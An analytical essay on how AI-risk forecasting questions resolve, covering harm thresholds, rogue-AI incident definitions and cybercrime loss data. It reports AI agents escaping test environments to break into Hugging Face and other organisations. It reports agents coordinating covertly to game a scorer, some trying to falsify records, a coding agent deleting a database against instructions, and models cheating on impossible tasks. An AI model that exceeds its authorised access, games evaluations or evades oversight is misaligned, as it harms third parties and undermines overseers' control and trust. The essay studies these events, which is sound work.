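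A question may resolve no after a real disaster if people can't agree on the cause. *Will AI fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals*, a forecast by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, gives a 59% chance that misaligned AI will do measurable damage to society at a systemic level by 2046. FutureSearch says the number is so high because "misaligned" is defined broadly, and includes large-scale deliberate misuse and the erosion of democracy. It says the number isn't higher because people could blame the same damage on misuse, corporate negligence or failing institutions, and a yes requires broad agreement among researchers, governments and international bodies.

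On Manifold's market with six deadlines, the creator intends to void any year that has borderline cases but no clear one. Traders get their stakes back if a year is voided, so the price reflects the chance of a yes only among outcomes that aren't voided. If traders see a 20% chance of a clear AI disaster, a 20% chance of only borderline cases, and a 60% chance of neither, the fair price is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%, though the chance of a yes is 20%. One trader objected that voiding would also take back any profit people had already made, and suggested resolving unclear years to a percentage. The creator thought that too subjective but was open to resolving them to 50%.

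### Boeing, CrowdStrike and DeepSeek

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people. In both cases, an automatic flight-control system called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Either crash was large enough for LEAP's question and for the smaller question on Metaculus.

MCAS came up in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a forum discussion that began with a request for help with a draft question almost identical to Metaculus' smaller one. The draft covered events "precipitated by AI", while the Metaculus question uses the phrase "AI malfunction". One participant asked how much AI a system like MCAS would need before such a crash counted. The participant did not think MCAS was AI, and nobody in the discussion could identify any machine learning in it. The two crashes would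 therefore not resolve any of these questions.

If a future version of MCAS used machine learning, however, the clauses would conflict. The participant distinguished between an AI system that turns out to be untrustworthy and one that performs reasonably well inside a badly designed whole. A model that reacts to a false sensor reading as its designers intended belongs in the second group, so it is doubtful that it malfunctioned. Negligence would also be a problem, because Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, and Boeing had let the system depend on one sensor. By the second crash, Boeing and the regulators had known about the danger for months. Under Metaculus' rules, the question could plausibly resolve no despite 346 deaths, whereas it would resolve yes under Manifold's "but for" test.

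On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Parametrix, a firm that monitors and insures against such outages, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion. That is more than five times the damage threshold of Metaculus' smaller question and Manifold's market, and about a twentieth of LEAP's.

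The outage does not count because an ordinary software error caused it. But a commenter on Manifold suggested that it might count if ChatGPT or a similar system had written the faulty code. Someone replied that it would not, because a person would have reviewed, edited and submitted the code, and nobody blames AI for bugs in code they wrote with smart autocomplete. That argument is weaker when people review less of the code. If an AI system wrote and released an update by itself, there would be no human author to blame, although a strict resolver could still call the lack of review negligence.

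On 27 January 2025, investors sold technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value that day, and the technology sector lost about $1 trillion in total. These losses were far larger than any of the thresholds above, and they would not have happened without an AI model. But the model had worked well. Share prices fell because investors now expected other companies to earn lower profits, and those companies' customers stood to gain from cheaper AI.

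Manifold's market with six deadlines generally excludes swings in share prices, including an AI-caused crash with a quick recovery, like the "flash crash" of 2010. But Manifold's question on loss of control in 2026 counts "economic harm from market disruptions". DeepSeek's model would still not count, because nobody had lost control of it. A rogue trading program that briefly wiped $1 trillion off share prices could resolve the 2026 question yes without affecting the market with six deadlines.

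The table shows the answer for each clause separately. The answers for Boeing and CrowdStrike assume, hypothetically, that AI was involved, because otherwise they would all be no.

| Clause | 737 MAX, if MCAS had been AI | CrowdStrike, if AI had written the update | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But for" the AI | Met | Met, unless a human would have made the same error | Met |
| AI as the proximate cause | Arguable, since Boeing, the airlines and the crews all played a part | Arguable, since people approved the update | Not met, since investors chose to sell |
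| Malfunction | Doubtful, since the system followed its design | Met | Not met |
| No human negligence | Probably not met | Not met if proper testing would have caught the error | Met |
| No market losses | Makes no difference, since the deaths suffice | Lost business counts, the fall in CrowdStrike's shares does not | No damage left to count |

### LEAP's harm event

In May and June 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an "AI-driven event" would reach the panel's thresholds by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming it did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds by 2035.

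A constant yearly risk would produce almost the same dates, so they don't imply that forecasters expect the danger to be concentrated in the next decade. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 25% and 50% gives roughly 16% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035. A steady chance of 3.9% a year gives 20% by 2031, 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. The odds are even by 2035 because the question is about the first such event, which is more likely to come early even when every year is equally dangerous.

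A forecast that the risk will stay at 4% a year is fairly optimistic. If hospitals, power grids and vehicles use ten times as much AI by 2050, a constant yearly risk means that each use has become about ten times safer.

The forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Infrastructure failures can kill 50 people; Texas attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm and blackouts of February 2021. Going by this list, a typical event that resolves the question yes would look much more like a deadlier version of the CrowdStrike outage than like a takeover.

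Harford suggests that people might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which they can observe. That seems right for risks that share a mechanism. If careless deployment causes many small accidents, it will probably cause some big ones. The argument is weaker for AI systems that deceive people to gain power. In the forum discussion about small disasters, one commenter expected to see such behaviour in small experiments, and thought it would be "rather too late to learn our lesson" once a deceptive system had done $1 billion of damage. If so, there could be no harmful event of this kind in the years before a takeover.

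The worst outcomes account for little of the 62%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, which would make up at most about a thirtieth of the 62%.

### Why the forecasting sites give higher rates

The sites' forecasts imply much more danger per year than LEAP's. The table uses Manifold's prices from 30 October 2025 and Metaculus' values from the same autumn. All the forecasts in the table predate the breaches by AI agents that companies began disclosing in July 2026.

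| Forecast | Threshold | Probability | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, smaller question | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% before 2032 | 23% |
| Manifold, six deadlines | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 71% by the end of 2030 | 21% from 2026 |
| Metaculus, larger question | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% before 2032 | 8% |
| LEAP, superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 70% by the end of 2050 | 5% |
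| LEAP, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by the end of 2050 | 4% |
| LEAP, public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 35% by the end of 2050 | 2% |

Manifold's average of 21% is more than five times the rate that LEAP's experts gave.

Thresholds explain part of this difference. Metaculus' two questions both concern malfunctions, and the yearly chance falls from 23% to 8% as the thresholds rise. But LEAP's thresholds for both deaths and money are lower than those of the Metaculus question with the higher thresholds, so any disaster large enough for that question is also large enough for LEAP's. Anyone who gives the larger disasters 8% a year should therefore give LEAP's event at least 8%, and the experts gave it half that. Thresholds therefore account for at most a factor of three, and something else must explain at least a factor of two.

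The clauses on cause don't seem to explain how the forecasts differ. Metaculus excludes disasters that people ordered or negligently allowed, while LEAP's forecasters had deliberate attacks and military systems in mind. If forecasters took these differences into account, LEAP's number should be higher than Metaculus', other things being equal. Manifold's market and the smaller Metaculus question have the same thresholds and almost the same rates, despite quite different rules on negligence. Metaculus' rate is slightly higher, although its rules are stricter. Many forecasters presumably answer the question in the title and give little thought to the clauses that will decide how it resolves.

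The remaining difference is who made the forecasts. LEAP shows how much this matters, because its three groups answered the same question in the same weeks, and the superforecasters' yearly rate was nearly three times the public's. The forecasts of LEAP's experts imply a chance of about 16% that AI will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2031. Metaculus' forecasters gave a 40% chance to a larger disaster by the same date, with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. One person could not coherently hold both views unless they understood "AI-driven" far more narrowly than "AI malfunction".

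The 40% median is a poor measure of the danger, however, because it was 25% with 36 forecasters and rose to 40% with only five more. Even 25% would be inconsistent with the forecasts of LEAP's experts, though.

Manifold's yearly figures are even less reliable. In July 2025, Manifold's prices implied a 4% chance of such a disaster in 2029 and a 36% chance in 2030, if none had happened earlier. By the end of October, these had become 17% and 24%, although the number of traders had risen only from 70 to 71. The average for 2026 to 2030 rose only from 19% to 21% a year, so it is a better guide to what traders believed than the figure for any single year.

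Markets with fewer traders can produce contradictory probabilities. In early 2025, a series of Manifold markets gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. On the market about a million deaths from rogue AI, which had only eight traders, the prices of the options up to 2050 add up to 36%, more than half the probability LEAP's experts gave to an event that might kill 50 people.

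## Which events of 2026 count as rogue AI incidents?

A rogue AI incident is an event in which an AI system acts beyond what its operators authorised and affects the outside world. This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so questions about such incidents can resolve yes over failures far too small to meet the harm-threshold questions' criteria. During 2026, events that might qualify came to light at four AI companies and a British government institute. Whether they count depends on a few words in each question and on who interprets them.

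### "Causes or attempts to cause"

The Manifold market on a public "rogue AI" incident by 2029 stood at 89% in July 2025. It resolves yes if a "major" AI system that nobody trained to be harmful "causes or attempts to cause significant harm" and the public learns of it. "Major" means close to the state of the art, regardless of how many people use the system. The 89% predates every event described below, and the creator may have resolved the market since then.

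The creator's promise to read "attempts" liberally makes it much easier for the question to resolve yes, because agents attempt far more prohibited actions than they complete. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incidents and 102 safety evaluations published since January 2025. In one of those evaluations, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in 3. Counting attempts instead of completed actions would include nearly eight times as many of these runs.

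The market's creator gives three examples that would resolve it to yes: an assistant that installs software to switch itself back on, a chatbot that in effect hacks the servers it runs on, and a chatbot that blackmails its users. One of the exclusions is harder to apply. If a graduate student trains an AI system to break out of toy test environments and it then breaks out of a real one, the market resolves to no, because it is about AI "spontaneously developing harmful goals" and this system is only more capable than intended. Most of the 2026 incidents resemble this excluded case, since they involved models that someone had told to attack a test target.

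### What happened, and to whom

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. These models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. There they ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They had also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

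The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most already had the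 answers they needed but wrongly thought the scorer would notice the cheating, so the attack gained them no points.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six were affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The earliest case dated from April. All three models believed they were still inside a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. One of them stopped its attack when it realised that the computer it had entered was unrelated to its exercise.

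The Google and Meta cases, and at least one of Anthropic's, happened in tests run by the security company Irregular. Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times and stopped each time once it identified the target as real. Meta's Muse Spark affected a real system in July, but Bouke found no information on whether it stopped by itself.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its cyber tests. Some of these actions affected real people and organisations. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear unsolvable to the agent.

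The last case is the least documented. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal containing statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September.

| Event | Left the test environment | Against instructions | Without the owner's permission | Harm | Told to attack something | How it ended |
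|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Servers compromised, private data taken | Yes, test software | OpenAI stopped the runs |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI noticed after 54 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Yes | Not knowingly | Yes | Unauthorised access | Yes, simulated targets | One model stopped itself, and Anthropic suspended its cyber tests |
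| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Actions against real people and organisations | Yes, test targets | The agents did not stop by themselves |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | Not knowingly | Yes | Three intrusions | Yes, test targets | Gemini stopped itself each time |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Unclear | Yes | A real system affected | Yes, test targets | Unclear |

The table has two columns on authorisation because an agent can obey its operator and still enter a system without the owner's permission. An apprentice locksmith who is told to practise on the door of number 12 but opens number 21 by mistake is trying to follow instructions, yet he still breaks into someone's home. Anthropic's models were in roughly that position. Manifold's market should probably not count their intrusions, since the models had developed no harmful goal.

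The Hugging Face intrusion seems to count as a rogue AI incident. Nobody had assigned Hugging Face as a target, and some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking it was "arguably unauthorized" before they or other agents continued. A strict resolver could still object that the agents were only trying to pass a test, which is not a harmful goal, or that OpenAI had partly trained them to behave this way. OpenAI did find that a training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, but it had not intended this, and hardly any AI misbehaviour could count if accidentally trained behaviour were excluded.

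### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

None of this comes close to the loss of control that most writers on AI risk describe. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They then distinguished three levels:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
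- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The threshold between the first two levels is about $1.4 billion in damage. It is the inflation-adjusted value of $1 billion, the point at which a 2011 US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion. Eight of the scenarios are bounded, and the other four end in extinction.

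All six events in the table are deviations, because nothing the companies have disclosed suggests losses anywhere near $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. They also use "deviation" for a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after being told to change nothing.

The Hugging Face case fits the scale less well than the others. The scale is supposed to measure both severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the system and the damage it has set off. But both are based on the same cost estimate, so there is no separate level for an event that costs little but is hard to stop. In early July, OpenAI's security team repaired the system that the agents had been misusing, which also wiped their message board. By 8 July the agents had built another board and were back on the internet. OpenAI took weeks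 to notice that it had lost some control. Once it understood what was happening, it regained control fairly easily by stopping the runs and locking away the main model's weights (its numerical parameters).

Under other definitions, the same event could count as a full loss of control. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that operate "beyond the scope intended" by their designers or operators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that wording also covers the deleted database, although Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters intended this.

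The Manifold market on a loss-of-control incident in 2026, at 25% in May, defines such incidents broadly but requires $100 million in damages. The Hugging Face agents acted in ways their developers had not intended and evaded oversight, so they miss only the damage threshold. Software can cause that much damage without any autonomy, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024 when it caused an outage that cost billions. One trader still found it hard to imagine an AI incident that expensive unless the system could also establish itself permanently on unsecured servers. A system could also do that without causing much damage.

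The agents could have become much harder to stop if they had copied the weights of an OpenAI model to computers outside the company. On 9 September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"* put the chance that such a theft would be confirmed before 2027 at 7%. This figure excludes any theft that nobody discovers in time.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly AIRO forecasts, the questions on deaths and financial losses have thresholds far above anything in the table. For these questions, the July events are only evidence about the chance of something much worse.

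### Evaluation errors or early warnings?

Many people who looked at these events saw them as badly run tests. The companies had told the models to hack, often with fewer safeguards than usual. In 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, a supposedly isolated environment had an open route to the internet, and only one incident happened in ordinary commercial use. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. The breaches were also very rare, with Anthropic's six affected runs amounting to about one in 23,500.

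OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one we get. A United Nations scientific panel on AI treated it as an early warning of humans losing control of AI. Many of the agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds but kept going, and some looked for ways to falsify their records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

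The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Bouke splits the chance that an agent breaks out on a given attempt into two factors:

chance of a breakout = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

Bad test design explains the second factor, but the case for treating the incidents as a warning rests on the first, which will still matter when agents work in real companies, where they often need internet access to do their jobs. Incident reports can't separate the two factors because they describe the attempt that succeeded, but not how many other attempts the agents made or how many the environment blocked.

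How readily an agent gives up also affects whether it breaks out. Suppose a task is impossible, and on each attempt the agent has a 1% chance of breaking out and a 4% chance of giving up. One such agent in five will eventually break out (1 / (1 + 4)). An agent that never gives up will eventually break out, however small the chance on each attempt. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and the agents rarely gave up. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the message board.

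This supports both sides. In another experiment in the audit, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of impossible programming tasks, but on only 9% when it could refer the task to a human. Better test design would probably have prevented much of the trouble. But customers also give agents impossible tasks without knowing it, and many won't think to let the agent refer them to a human.

"Evaluation error" seems a fair description of Anthropic's and Google's cases. Those models attacked what they took to be their targets, and Gemini's behaviour after it recognised the mistake is mildly reassuring. The term fits the Hugging Face intrusion poorly, because the gap in containment does not explain why hundreds of agents exploited it after some of them had worked out that they shouldn't. Even in that case, there is little evidence of hostile intent. According to Greenblatt, the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive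 humans, and all the falsified records that investigators found were easily noticed tests.

### Who decides the borderline cases?

A market from before these events shows how much a resolution can depend on the judge. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* took its title from Rob Toews's list of 2025 predictions in Forbes. Toews expected an AI model to do something like secretly copying itself to another server, most likely without harming anyone. The market's creator promised to resolve it by Toews's own later verdict, even if everyone else disagreed. In April 2025 the market stood at 48%.

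One trader wrote that he would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and the verdict did not depend on the author, whose earlier verdicts he had found questionable. This implies that he attributed more than half of the 48% price to the loose wording and the author's role in judging the outcome. Someone else pointed out that a Tesla driving itself into a truck was arguably an AI safety incident too, and had already happened.

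The sceptical trader then wrote a stricter Manifold market, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, which required a direct link between the incident and a problem with the AI system or its misuse. It excluded errors by drivers and operators. The first complaint was that nothing would ever meet this standard, and that the result "will say more about the resolver than the question".

Other sites have different people make such decisions. At Kalshi, a staff member with good judgment decides, according to Astral Codex Ten. On Polymarket, according to interest.co.nz, holders of a particular cryptocurrency token vote on disputes, and they may have money on the outcome. Metaculus normally relies on its administrators, but for some questions it appoints a resolution council, a person or small group chosen in advance to decide. A council that knows the field seems the best of these options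 for rogue AI incidents, because the hard part is understanding what a system did and why.

But a council can judge only the evidence it sees, and the company that ran the agents usually holds that evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive people. METR also admits that a full inquiry could take months. At OpenAI, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. Their agreement with the company excluded the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

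Even the date of an incident can be disputed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the Hugging Face case to 11 July 2026, while Bouke lists it under May, when the agents' unauthorised communication began. A question about incidents "after 1 June" could therefore resolve either way, depending on which date the resolver uses.

### Rewriting the question

A few clauses in Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* can prevent such arguments. The market had seven traders and stood at 21% in April 2026. It requires that insiders at the damaged company started the agent without intending it to damage the company, and that a "preponderance of the evidence" supports every condition, meaning that each is more likely true than not. Because OpenAI started the agents, the damage to its own systems could count, but the damage to Hugging Face could not.

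The question about a "rogue AI" incident can be made similarly precise. A new version might have the title "Will AI agents knowingly break into an outside organisation's computer systems in 2027 or 2028?", with these rules:

| Part | Manifold's version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Any major AI not trained to cause harm" | One or more AI agents working on a task from a developer, tester or customer. The task may be to attack a test target, but nobody may have directed the agents at the victim |
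| Authorisation | Not specified | Neither the operator nor the owner of the system allowed the access, and the agents' recorded reasoning or messages show that they knew the system was outside their task |
| Outcome | "Causes or attempts to cause significant harm" | Knowing this, the agents run code on the system, or copy, change or delete private data. Blocked attempts do not count, and there is no minimum cost |
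| Evidence | Public information, or what the creator hears privately and may use | A published report by the operator, the victim, a public authority or outside investigators who have read the logs |
| Judge | The market's creator | Three people named in advance, with no bets on the question and no ties to AI developers, who decide by majority and publish their reasons |
| Date | "By 2029" | The break-in happens between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, and the report appears by 31 December 2029 |

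The extra year for evidence is needed because companies are slow to find and disclose these incidents. The Australian case took 98 days to become public. If every incident took that long, a question about 2026 that requires publication by 31 December would exclude every incident after 24 September. The longest delay in Bouke's list is about eleven months.

If the new rules had applied to 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion would have resolved the question yes. Anthropic's and Google's cases would not have counted, because the models either didn't know that the systems were real or stopped when they found out. The British, Australian and Meta cases would depend on what the logs show the agents knew. If the logs stayed private, the judges would have to answer no, so a forecast on this question would give the probability of a documented break-in and understate the probability that a break-in happens.

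The knowledge requirement is a choice, and some forecasters would reasonably drop it. Someone who wants to know whether companies can keep their agents contained should count every break-in, including those by models that believed they were in a simulation, because the organisations whose systems Claude entered were breached whatever it believed.

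## What do questions about AI and cyberattacks measure?

In most cyberattacks that involve AI, a criminal or a spy uses the system as a tool, unlike in the break-ins of summer 2026, when nobody had told the AI companies' agents to attack their victims. Forecasting questions measure these attacks by the total losses victims report in a year, by whether a single attack does more than a stated amount of damage, or by whether AI carried out most of an attack. One measure can rise without the others. Scammers using AI-generated photographs could double the yearly total without any single large attack, and a spy agency could let AI run a whole operation without causing measurable financial loss.

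### The FBI's yearly total

LEAP's cybercrime question uses the losses people report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). These losses totaled $10.3 billion for 2022. For 2025 they totaled $20.877 billion, from more than a million complaints, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

Fraud accounts for 85% of that money. Investment scams come first in IC3's list of the costliest crimes, with $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment, follows with $3 billion, and fake technical support with $2.1 billion. The two categories for data breaches total only $1.7 billion.

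The total leaves out losses that victims don't report to the FBI, and CyberScoop notes that nobody knows how many such victims there are. It also leaves out most costs other than the stolen money. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes it as mainly a count of money that goes from a victim's account to a criminal's. If hackers shut down a factory for a month and the owner refuses to pay a ransom, the total excludes most of the damage.

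Their own estimate of the worldwide cost is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion and businesses another $200 billion, including cleanup costs. The rest is spending on security. They scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, so the result doesn't depend on who files a complaint.

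The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI-related scams, according to iDrop News' *FBI Says Cybercrime Cost Americans a Record $21 Billion in 2025*. These scams accounted for 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The true share could be higher, because someone who sent money after hearing a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. The share caused by AI, which is what matters for forecasts, could also be lower, because some of these scams would have worked without it.

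### LEAP's forecasts and the existing trend

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts what the FBI's total would be if AI progress is slow until 2030, and if it is rapid. Losses had roughly doubled in the three years to 2025, growing by an average of 26.6% a year ((20.877 / 10.3)^(1/3) = 1.266). The middle column of the table shows losses if that growth continues.

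| Year | Median, slow AI progress | Growth of 2022–2025 continued | Median, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $26 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $42 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $86 billion | $70 billion |

The trend is above the slow-progress median from the start, and by 2031 it is well above the rapid-progress median too. Experts therefore expected growth to slow even if AI matches or surpasses the best humans. Their rapid-progress medians imply growth of 48% in 2026, 27% a year until 2028 and only 12% a year after that. Oddly, growth is slowest at the end, when AI is most capable. The $6 billion gap between the scenarios in 2026 is also surprisingly large, because the year was almost half over when the experts answered. Some of them may have raised every figure when they read the word "rapid".

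But there are good reasons to expect a slowdown. More than half of the losses in 2025, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, according to Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime*. If cryptocurrency prices fell, or exchanges began to delay suspicious transfers, the total could stop growing even if scammers' AI improved. Banks and software companies can also use AI, and Lukosiute and colleagues think AI could help defenders more than attackers.

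Part of the growth in reported losses may also come from more victims reporting. According to figures in SecurityWeek, complaints rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%. If some of the new complaints came from people who would not have reported before, that source of growth will end once most victims report, but this could take a long time. If Americans bear a quarter of the $200 billion that individuals lose worldwide, in line with their share of the world economy, they lose about $50 billion a year, and reported losses could more than double without any additional crime.

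Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2024 and by 26% in 2025, so growth has not slowed yet. The experts' median forecast for 2031 in the slow-progress scenario requires average growth of 14% a year, which looks low, although three years is a short record. But in the rapid scenario, they gave a one-in-four chance to losses of $93 billion or more by 2031, which is above the trend.

This makes the result hard to interpret. A total of $70 billion in 2031 would exactly match the experts' median for rapid AI progress, but it would be lower than if AI had changed nothing and losses had kept growing as before. Nobody will be able to observe the other scenario for comparison.

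Existing kinds of attack could produce the 52% difference between the two medians for 2031. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) split AI's contribution to cyber harm into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. These factors multiply, so an 11% increase in each is enough (1.11⁴ = 1.52). Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that cybercrime data are too incomplete to detect such gradual increases directly. They also calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime worldwide would cost an additional $100 billion a year. LEAP's harm event requires the same amount, but millions of separate frauds would presumably not count as one event.

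### What the largest attacks cost

WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017, may have been the most costly cyberattacks so far, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. North Korea's WannaCry encrypted files on about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Russia's NotPetya wiped computers in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies that did business there. Neither would have added much to a total like the FBI's, because very few of WannaCry's victims paid the ransom, and most of NotPetya's cost was lost business and repairs.

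Nobody knows what either attack cost to within a factor of two.

| Attack | Estimated damage | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $2.6 billion | A Ukrainian minister's claim that it cost 0.5% of GDP, adjusted for incomes in other countries |
| NotPetya | $9.1 billion | Losses reported by eight companies, plus revenue lost further down their supply chains |
| NotPetya | $17 billion | The previous estimate in 2026 dollars, with an allowance for losses in Ukraine |
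| WannaCry | $1 billion | Losses of English hospitals, scaled up to the world |
| WannaCry | $4 billion | NotPetya's cost per infected computer, applied to WannaCry's infections |
| WannaCry | $8 billion | A magazine article from 2019 |

The $9.1 billion comes from Crosignani and colleagues (2023), the only academic study of NotPetya's cost with an explained method that Halstead and Righetti found. The eight companies reported $1.8 billion in losses. Businesses that depended on them lost another $7.3 billion in revenue compared with similar businesses that didn't depend on them. The estimate may be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it excludes companies in Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections.

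WannaCry's cost is even less certain. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* repeats a figure of $8 billion from *Harvard Business Review*. Halstead and Righetti treat $4 billion as an upper bound, because WannaCry did less damage to each computer than NotPetya did. Their $1 billion figure is based on a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million, but the British government's estimate for the health service was £92 million.

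This uncertainty matters most when the estimated damage is close to a forecasting question's threshold. Suppose forecasters in 2017 had been asked whether a single cyberattack would do at least $10 billion of damage. The question would resolve no on the published estimate of $9.1 billion for NotPetya, but yes if that estimate were adjusted for inflation to $12.4 billion.

### How often do attacks that large happen?

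Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009 that wiped or encrypted data and caused at least $1 billion in damage, a rate of about 13% a year. Only NotPetya plausibly reached $10 billion, so the rate for attacks of that size is about 6% a year. Because that estimate is based on a single case, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 35% a year.

The two cases are not really independent. Both worms used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017, and without that leak there might have been no cases.

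Counting only worms also leaves out other expensive attacks. UnitedHealth put the cost of the 2024 ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare at about $3 billion, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion. Adding just these two attacks to the count doubles the rate.

A longer record gives a much higher figure. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer listed 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each with damage of more than about $800 million. But where sources disagreed, he used the higher estimate, because he wanted to show that even then the risk was smaller than many people claimed. One of his sources put the damage from the Melissa worm of 1999 at more than $1 billion, whereas the figure in the worm author's plea agreement was more than $80 million. At one US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage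 from another worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

| Which attacks count | Minimum damage | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansmeyer's list, 1998–2023 | About $800 million | 21 | 0.8 |
| Worms since 2009 | $1 billion | 2 | 0.13 |
| The same worms and the two later attacks | $1 billion | 4 | 0.25 |
| NotPetya alone, since 2009 | $10 billion | 1 | 0.06 |

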